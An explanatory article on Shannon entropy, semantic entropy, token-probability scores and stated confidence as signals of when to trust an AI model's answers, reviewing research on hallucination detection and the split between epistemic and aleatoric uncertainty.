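# Entropy and other uncertainty measures as guides to when to trust an AI system

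## What entropy measures and what it means to trust an AI system

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. Many AI models produce such distributions. A medical classifier assigns a probability to each diagnosis, and a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Researchers can therefore use entropy as an uncertainty measure, which is any number computed from a model's outputs or internal states that should rise when the model's answer is less certain.

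Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system whether two medicines are safe to take together. The system answers yes and shows a low uncertainty score beside the answer. The pharmacist can accept the answer, look the combination up or ignore the system. Whether the score should affect that choice depends partly on what entropy measures and partly on what it means to trust an AI system.

### Surprisal and entropy

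Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, built entropy from the probabilities of individual outcomes. The surprisal of an outcome x with probability p(x) is

s(x) = log₂(1/p(x)) = −log₂ p(x)

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits. A certain outcome has a surprisal of 0 bits, an outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The logarithm also makes the surprisals of independent events add up. For example, two heads in a row from a fair coin have a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits, one for each toss.

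Surprisal depends on the distribution in use. Science4All's *Shannon’s Information Theory*, an online introduction, illustrates this with the name Lê, which is common in Vietnam but rare in western countries, so meeting someone called Lê is more informative in the West. Similarly, the same answer can have high surprisal under one model and low surprisal under another.

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

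H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

If a model gives yes and no each a probability of 50% on a yes-or-no question, each answer has a surprisal of 1 bit, and the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the model gives yes 90% and no 10%, the surprisals are about 0.15 and 3.32 bits, and the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. At 99% and 1% the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, and at 100% it is zero. The maximum for n possible answers is log₂ n bits, reached when all are equally likely, so four answers allow up to 2 bits.

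Entropy is calculated only from the model's own probabilities, so a model that gives 90% to the right answer can have the same entropy as one that gives 90% to the wrong answer. Comparing a model's probabilities with the facts requires a different measure, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). This is the average extra surprisal from predicting with distribution Q when the outcomes follow distribution P.

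The entropy of a model's predictions can be much lower than the average surprisal of the correct answers. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to yes on each of a batch of similar questions, but yes is correct for only 60% of them. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while the average surprisal of the correct answers under the model's probabilities is about 1.42 bits. Of this average, 0.97 bits is the entropy of the true 60/40 split, and 0.45 bits is the divergence of the model's probabilities from that split. A developer with an answer key can calculate all of these figures, but the pharmacist has only the entropy of 0.47 bits.

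### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use the word "trust" for a feeling about a system, for the act of using it and sometimes for a quality of the system itself. Research on automation separated these meanings well before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so a pharmacist who accepts the system's answer without looking it up is relying on the system whether or not they trust it.

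Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, in a sequence they take from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Operators who were sure of their own skill and had little trust in the automation tended to keep manual control, while those with little confidence in themselves leaned towards the automatic controller. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in reliance from a change in trust ratings alone, or the reverse. A long queue at the pharmacy counter, for example, could change how much staff rely on a system without changing how much they trust it.

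Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties it to a contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The same system can be trustworthy for keeping patients' data private but not for catching rare drug interactions. A person trusts the system when they believe it will keep the contract and accept being vulnerable if it does not.

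Researchers do not all use "trust" and "reliance" in the same way. Jacovi and colleagues reserve "reliance" for objects to which people attribute no intentions, such as a stool, and prefer "trust" for AI because people tend to treat it as having a mind. Other work uses "reliance" for a behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. This behavioural sense is more useful for the question of when to check an answer, because experimenters can observe whether people accept an answer or check it.

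People can trust an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Researchers call this misuse. They call the opposite failure disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to AI and describes the ideal as public trust that fits the technology's stage of development.

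Lee and See divide the fit between trust and capability into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the overall match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable it is. (For probabilities, calibration instead means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.) Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system's capability varies widely but a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor, even if average trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user's trust has high temporal specificity if it rises when the system is performing well and falls when it is not.

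An uncertainty measure could help with resolution and specificity. An accuracy figure of, say, 85% supports a single level of trust for every answer, and the pharmacist cannot tell from it which answers belong to the other 15%. Jacovi and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice. If a user learns from an explanation that the model does better on some recognisable types of case than on others, the user can reasonably trust it on those cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They mention probabilities that track the model's uncertainty as one way to provide that access.

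They add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive, the trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. They propose measuring trust, changing the model's real ability (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. Warranted trust should change with the model's ability. An uncertainty display could easily fail this test. If users trusted a system more because it showed a figure in bits, and would have trusted it just as much had the figures been random, the added trust would be unwarranted.

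Warranted distrust is desirable for the same reason. Few systems will fulfill every relevant contract, and a user who knows where a system fails can still benefit from using it elsewhere. An uncertainty measure is working properly when it leads people to doubt an answer that warrants doubt.

Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust requires risk. In their view, a user study that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where an error has no consequences for them, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined the datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explainable language processing, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and enough at stake to make trust a meaningful question.

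### The claim that high entropy lowers trust

Mylrea and Robinson (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Trust Framework and Maturity Model* that high entropy in an AI system can reduce people's trust in it, especially where humans and machines work together under uncertainty, conflict and competition. They reason that trust depends on consistency and reliability, so people lose trust in a system whose outputs are disordered or unpredictable.

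The idea draws on two earlier bodies of work, neither of which is about a language model's answers. In 1976, the systems theorist Roger Conant used information theory to analyse systems with many interacting parts. He treated the dependence of one part on another as a flow of information, and argued that selecting relevant information, coordinating the parts and passing information through the system compete for its limited computing resources. Mylrea and Robinson take from Conant the concept of variety, which they interpret as the diversity of a system's responses. They acknowledge that work on biological and cognitive systems must be carefully adapted to apply to AI.

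The other source is William Lawless, who studies teams of humans and machines. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, uses entropy to describe how well a team is organised and how much it achieves. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023), in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, divide this into two quantities. They say structural entropy production, which concerns how a team is arranged and how smoothly it can work together, should be as low as possible so that energy is free for the task. Maximum entropy production concerns what the team accomplishes. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, summarise the goal as low entropy in a team's structure and maximum entropy in its output.

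That goal fits awkwardly with the claim about trust, because Lawless treats high entropy in the output as a mark of success, while Mylrea and Robinson treat unpredictable output as a reason for distrust. The conflict arises largely because they use "entropy" in two senses. Sometimes they mean disorder in an organisation or a system, as when they describe a company that wastes its resources after a data breach. Elsewhere they mean Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in what an algorithm produces. Only Shannon's entropy can be calculated for each answer, because it is based on a probability distribution over possible answers. A company's disorder can't be calculated from a chatbot's reply, so a finding about organisational disorder would not help the pharmacist decide whether to look up the combination.

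Mylrea and Robinson also observe that, conversely, very predictable output can lower trust, because users may take it as a sign that a system lacks creativity or adaptability. They suggest that some controlled randomness might make a system more engaging, though they say this needs exploring. They recommend balancing novelty and consistency. The two observations are compatible if they concern different tasks. Someone who wants story ideas may welcome variety that would alarm a pharmacist asking about a dose. In that case, no general rule connects entropy to trust, because the effect depends on what the person wanted from the answer. If designers add randomness to please users, output entropy also becomes a poorer guide to errors, because it rises with no change in the model's knowledge.

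The evidence for the claim is thin. Mylrea and Robinson support it with a reading of the literature and two illustrative company cases. Their framework has seven pillars, including explainability, data privacy and accountability. Assessors score an organisation's controls under each pillar from 0 to 3: a control earns 1 if the organisation has documented it, 2 if it also manages it and 3 if it also tests it. In the first case, a hypothetical story set at Apple, an engineer uses code from a language model, the code turns out to be a competitor's stolen property, and the company scores 0 for explainability. In the second, a company with strong controls scores 3 for explainability, the only pillar scored in either case. Mylrea and Robinson did not calculate the entropy of a model's answers or measure any user's trust in either case. Lawless and Moskowitz, introducing the journal issue that carried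 the article, describe its data as "notional". The cases show how an organisation might apply the scoring system, but not whether people trust high-entropy systems less. They also don't compare competitive settings with calmer ones, so the part of the claim about competition rests on theory alone.

Lee and See describe older studies of process control in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error, which operators could learn to compensate for. This is evidence that unpredictability affects trust, but the operators were reacting to faults they experienced, not to a displayed entropy value.

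Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) give a more formal version of the idea in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*. In their theory, an observer has a mental model of how a system should behave. The further the system departs from it, the more uncertain the observer feels and the less trustworthy the system seems. They define overall trustworthiness as T = 1/(1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|), where Tᵢ is the share of the necessary qualities that the system has and Tₚ is its trustworthiness as the observer perceives it. T is highest when the two are equal. A useless system that everyone knows to be useless therefore gets a perfect score, so T is better read as a measure of how well perception matches reality than of how good the system is. The theory also concerns the observer's uncertainty, which can be low even when the model's is high, because a very unsure model can still give the fluent, confident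 reply that a user expects. Bisconti and colleagues leave the experiments for later work.

Mylrea and Robinson also propose other information-theoretic tools, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They argue that a small divergence between a model's predictions and the true distribution is a sign that the model is trustworthy. This is closer to what a user needs than entropy is, because it compares the predictions with the truth. Their argument assumes that a true distribution exists, but computing the divergence also requires knowing that distribution, and nobody does for a new question at the pharmacy counter. Entropy can still be computed then, and its usefulness depends on how well it can substitute for the comparison with the truth.

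### Four links between entropy and a better decision

For entropy to guide trust in a single answer, four things have to be true.

The entropy value has to reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer. If a model phrases one fact in ten different ways, entropy computed over exact wordings would be high even if the model has no uncertainty about the fact. Semantic entropy is meant to address this by grouping sampled answers by meaning before computing entropy.

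Entropy can guide trust in a model only if it predicts the model's errors. A model can put 99% of its probability on a false answer, and its entropy will be as low as if the answer were true. How often this happens has to be measured, and it may differ between models and subjects.

People have to understand the signal. Few pharmacists would guess that 0.47 bits corresponds to a 90/10 split, or that a 70/30 split gives 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1. A percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" may be easier to read, but it is a different signal, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

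Finally, the uncertainty display has to improve people's decisions. A pharmacist may understand it and still look up every drug combination, so it has no effect. Or it may lead the pharmacist to make extra checks on right answers while accepting wrong ones that the system gave with high confidence. To measure whether decisions improve, researchers have to compare people who see the display with people who do not, and count how often each group accepts right answers and catches wrong ones.

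## Computing an uncertainty measure for a model's answer

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so its entropy can be calculated directly from the formula. A language model instead writes one small piece of text at a time, with a new set of probabilities for each piece, and a short reply to the pharmacist may take thirty steps. Developers can combine these probabilities into one number for the whole answer in several ways. Some methods add almost no computation, while others multiply the computation needed for a reply by ten.

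### Token entropy

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σ exp(lₘ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a very high one makes all tokens about equally likely. The system draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

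Token entropy is the entropy of this distribution at a single step, taken over every token in the vocabulary.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. The model assigns 60% to "raise", 30% to "cut" and 10% to "hold", which gives an entropy of about 1.30 bits. The paper reports 0.90 because it uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Many papers do the same, so a developer who borrows a threshold from one has to check the unit.

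The usual measure for a whole answer is the mean of its token entropies. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens, but commercial interfaces return at most 20. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) found that a short list is enough at most steps. Across 180,000 tokens from the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the ten most likely tokens typically covered all but 0.01% of the probability. They also note that interfaces usually return probabilities computed at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the developer has chosen, so lowering the temperature to get steadier answers does not lower the measured entropy.

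The model has to compute these probabilities anyway to write the reply, so token entropy takes almost no extra computation. Its weakness is that it counts uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. If a model is equally likely to start its reply with "Adults" or "The", the first token has an entropy of 1 bit, even if both openings lead to the same dose.

### The likelihood of the answer, and why length matters

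Likelihood uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote. The probability of the whole answer is the product of their probabilities, each one conditional on the question and the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood is the answer's surprisal, the sum of the surprisals of its tokens:

NLL = −Σ log₂ p(token | question, earlier tokens)

This measure rates long answers as more uncertain than short ones, even when the model gives every token the same probability. If each token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and an NLL of 0.76 bits, while a twenty-token answer has a probability of 12% and an NLL of 3.04 bits. The usual remedy is to divide the NLL by the number of tokens, which gives 0.15 bits per token for both answers. The result is called the mean negative log-likelihood. Perplexity, a common measure in language modelling, is the same quantity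 on an exponential scale.

Dividing by length amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on how long an answer is. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction because it has worked in practice, but they say it has little theoretical support. It can also hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a model writes a twenty-token sentence about a dose, giving the number of milligrams a probability of 30% and each of the other nineteen tokens 99%. The mean negative log-probability is about 0.10 bits per token, so the sentence looks more certain than one with every token at 90%.

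Some newer scores therefore use the highest value in the answer as well as the mean. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose the Calibrated Entropy Score:

CES = √(F(mean token entropy) × F(highest token entropy))

F(z) is the fraction of token entropies at or below z in a reference set of answers. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and one highly uncertain token can raise it even when the average entropy is low. Computing the score requires the same list of probabilities as token entropy, whereas mean negative log-likelihood requires only the probability of each chosen token.

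### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy compares several replies to the same question, whereas token entropy and likelihood are computed from a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when they asked a model for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, an inconsistency that a single reply would not reveal.

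Suppose the pharmacist asks a question about a dose. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Sample several answers. The system puts the same question to the model ten times, changing only the random seed, and gets ten differently worded replies.
2. Group the answers that entail each other. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The single word "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies the full sentence. Here six replies mean dose A, three mean dose B and one means dose C.
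3. Add up the probability of each group. Counting each reply equally, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
4. Take the entropy of the groups: 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits.

Each of the ten wordings appears once, so entropy over the wordings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If all ten replies meant dose A, this entropy would still be 3.32 bits, but semantic entropy would fall to zero.

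The third step can also use token probabilities. This version computes each reply's probability from its tokens, normally with the length correction, then adds up the probabilities in each group and divides each sum by the total so that the groups sum to 1. The simpler version in the example, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the replies. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

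A second model usually judges entailment. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a small model trained for this task, and several general chatbots, and chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Their algorithm compares each new reply with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. If all ten replies differ in meaning, this takes 45 comparisons, each in two directions. Generating the ten extra replies usually takes more computation than comparing them.

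The number of samples also limits the score. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains that five samples can give at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so a threshold set with ten samples does not apply to five.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that accompany some of the questions, because with the passages the models made too few errors to study. For each question they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and one at 0.1, which they marked as right or wrong.

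AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached 0.790, while entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.691. Both used ten samples, so the gain came from the grouping. A correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right, reached 0.687.

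An AUROC of 0.790 still means that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one about one time in five. The method also could not detect some of the errors, because a model that learned a false fact in training will repeat it in every sample.

Longer texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the results into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They scored each claim by averaging the semantic entropy over its questions. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, but it can require dozens of extra replies for a single paragraph.

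The grouping step can fail even for short answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some replies gave the year and others the exact date, so the algorithm put them in different groups and scored the answer as uncertain, although the replies were compatible. In the dosage example, if two of the six replies for dose A added "with food" and were grouped separately, the semantic entropy would rise from 1.30 to 1.85 bits with no added disagreement about the dose.

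In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved the grouping by combining exact matches, a numerical measure of similarity and entailment. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.828 to 0.870 for Llama3-8B and from 0.817 to 0.833 for Qwen3-14B.

### Cheaper ways to estimate semantic entropy

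Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, asked whether a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text, already contain the information that sampling reveals. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one reply, then sampled ten more replies and used them to label the question as having high or low semantic entropy. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the hidden state. Training requires no answer key, since the labels come from the model's own replies.

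Once trained, the probe needs the state from only a single reply and adds almost no computation. It also works, slightly less accurately, on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Across models and datasets, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues also tested a probe by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although the probe's training had included no such passages.

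The semantic entropy probes predicted errors about as well as correctness probes on kinds of question seen in training. On datasets left out of training, they did better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model. They did not match full semantic entropy computed from ten samples. A probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, so it suits organisations that run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own machines.

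Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, kept the sampling but needed fewer samples. The discrete method treats the shares in a small sample as the true probabilities, so two replies that agree give an entropy of zero, even though a third might differ. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior belief about how the model's probability is spread over possible meanings and updates it with each reply. In the basic version, the expected entropy in nats is

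E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + cⱼ)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

Here K is the number of possible meanings, N the number of samples, cⱼ the number of samples with meaning j, α the strength of the prior belief, and ψ the digamma function, which standard software computes. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.66 bits if two samples agree and 0.36 bits if ten agree.

The full method also uses the probability of each reply. If the model gave one sentence a probability of 95%, its meaning has a probability of at least 95% and the entropy must be low, so even a single sample is informative. Because K is unknown, the method estimates it from a set of training questions (200 in the paper's tests). The method can also keep sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, which means taking more samples for harder questions.

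On three models and four datasets, this approach needed 41% fewer samples on average to match the AUROC of earlier estimators. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.670 for the discrete method, and five gave 0.763, compared with 0.734. With two samples from Mistral-Small-24B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, however, it scored 0.667, lower than the 0.698 for the plain likelihood of a single answer.

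### Asking the model how confident it is

Stated confidence is a probability or verbal rating of certainty that the model gives when asked. Getting it requires access only to the model's text output and uses a few extra tokens or one more short request. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) describes two ways to get it. In the one-stage method, the model gives an answer and a confidence score in response to a single prompt. In the two-stage method, it answers first and gives the score in response to a second prompt.

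For long answers, *SeSE* (2025) obtains a score for each claim, either as the model splits the text into claims or after it has listed them all. In some methods, the model answers with words such as "very likely", which are then converted to numbers. This adds a choice about which number to assign to each phrase.

Asking a model to rate its confidence can change its answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that when a model works through a mathematics problem and rates its confidence in the same response, the wording of the prompt may change its reasoning, lower its accuracy or make it overconfident. The two-stage method avoids part of this problem because the model answers before it is asked for a score.

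A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses it alongside stated confidence. P(True) can give finer distinctions than a stated confidence such as "90%", but it requires access to token probabilities.

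A model's stated confidence can differ from other measures of its uncertainty, so results for one measure may not hold for another, even on the same model and questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence and with entropy over the answer options, using Qwen2.5-14B in 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token-probability confidence in 15 of the 16. Its link with low entropy was generally weaker, and higher stated confidence often went with higher entropy instead.

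### Comparisons on newer models

Semantic entropy has less of a lead in more recent studies. Villani and colleagues compared 17 measures on ten models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and eight question datasets. Their Calibrated Entropy Score, which needs only one reply, beat semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 model-dataset combinations, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini, even plain mean token entropy scored higher than standard semantic entropy on all eight datasets, including 0.748 against 0.602 on SQuAD.

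One possible reason is that newer models often repeat the same answer in every sample. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, while token probabilities can still differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records mean negative log-likelihood as well as semantic entropy because low token probabilities may reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

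Villani and colleagues built the reference set for their score from the same responses they tested it on, which could make the score look better than it is. Mean token entropy uses no reference set, so that concern does not apply to it. Villani and colleagues tested only short answers and used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to judge which were wrong.

In two other studies, some entropy scores tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had this problem, while asking the model to evaluate its own answer did best, with an AUROC of 0.688. Tong and colleagues found the problem in token entropy, which had AUROCs between 0.17 and 0.32, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy scored above 0.5 on the same questions. Developers should therefore check on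 their own data that a score is higher for wrong answers before showing it to anyone.

The choice is harder still for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Once such a model has written "so the dose is 500 mg" in its working, it is nearly certain to give the same number in its final answer, whether or not the working was sound. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) examines this distortion in models that handle both images and text. Sampling avoids it because the model redoes its working in full for each sample, but this takes more computation.

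Responses are easy to group by meaning when a problem has a definite final answer. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) includes a simple measure that extracts the final answer from each response and computes the entropy of those answers, without using an entailment judge.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They measured agreement, which is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and stated confidence, averaged over the runs that gave that answer. They also took the plain average of the two, but did not use entropy. The table gives the mean AUROC for each of these three measures.

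| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Other science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs worked better than using either one alone over eight. This makes sense because agreement between two runs can only be 50% or 100%, so many questions tie, and stated confidence separates them. These results are averages, and performance varied by subject. On law questions, a single stated confidence reached only 0.574, and on 60 competition mathematics problems, agreement between two runs did much better than stated confidence. The three models are far smaller than the strongest commercial ones.

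### Which interfaces give access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities and hidden states, and so can compute every measure described here. Commercial models give less access, and how much they give varies between models from the same company. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not let developers set the temperature or see log probabilities, the form in which interfaces usually report token probabilities.

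Some earlier OpenAI models do return log probabilities. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirmed that requesting the 20 most likely tokens at each step works with GPT-4.1-nano. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting log probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but getting an empty list when also requiring the output to follow a fixed format. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log probabilities. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra.

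Google's models have also had gaps in their support for log probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them. It is unclear from this whether Google's own interface did.

Without token probabilities, a developer can still ask the model how confident it is, measure agreement between sampled answers or compute discrete semantic entropy. With GPT-6 Astra, a developer has to sample at the default temperature, so scores may not be comparable with published results at other settings. Pesaranghader and Li also mention using a separate open-weight model to compute the probability of the commercial model's answer. This measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, so it can mislead if the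 two models differ in knowledge or style.

The table below matches the measures to what a developer can access and afford.

| Situation | Measure | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly, without long working | Mean token entropy, ideally with the highest value | 10 to 20 token probabilities per step | Almost none |
| Interface returns only the chosen token's probability | Mean negative log-likelihood | Chosen token's probability | Almost none |
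| Short free-form answers, text only | Discrete semantic entropy | Text | 5 to 10 more replies, plus entailment checks |
| Same, with token probabilities and a small budget | Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy | Text and token probabilities | About 40% fewer replies, plus training questions |
| Open-weight model answering many questions | Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Training once, then almost none |
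| Reasoning model, text only | Stated confidence averaged with agreement | Text | One more full run |
| Only one reply affordable, text only | Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short request |

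## Separating lack of knowledge from questions with several good answers

The same entropy can call for different responses. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot a question and its sampled replies split evenly between two answers, which gives a semantic entropy of 1 bit. If the question is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, only insulin is right, so the model does not know and the pharmacist should look it up. If the question is which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes, metformin and several other drugs are plausible, and a well-informed model might split its replies in the same way. If the question is about a dose and doesn't say whether the patient is an adult or a child, the pharmacist should add that detail and ask again.

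Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, so in principle more training data or a better model would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world and remains however much the model learns. Ambiguous questions and questions with several good answers both produce aleatoric uncertainty, although a user can remove an ambiguity by adding detail.

### Splitting entropy with several models

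One way to separate the two kinds is to compare several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data settle the answer, the models should agree. Where the data leave a gap, each model may fill it differently. The total entropy, which is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information

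The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's prediction from the average prediction, so it measures how much the models disagree. In the usual interpretation, the average entropy is aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information is epistemic uncertainty. The table shows three cases with two models and two possible answers. Entropies are in bits.

| Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
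|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Total entropy is the same in these cases because the averaged prediction is always 50/50. When both models assign 50% to each answer, their predictions match and leave the answer open. But if each model assigns 100% to a different answer, at least one of them must have the probabilities wrong, and the pharmacist has a reason to check.

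Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treated ChatGPT with each set as a separate model. The average entropy differed very little between ambiguous and clear questions, though it should have been much higher for the ambiguous ones if the method worked.

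### Objections to the split, and replies

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. If a learner knows nothing about the probability of a yes, every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The total entropy is then 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. If the learner instead has two equally plausible models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, even though the learner has ruled out every probability except 0% and 100%.

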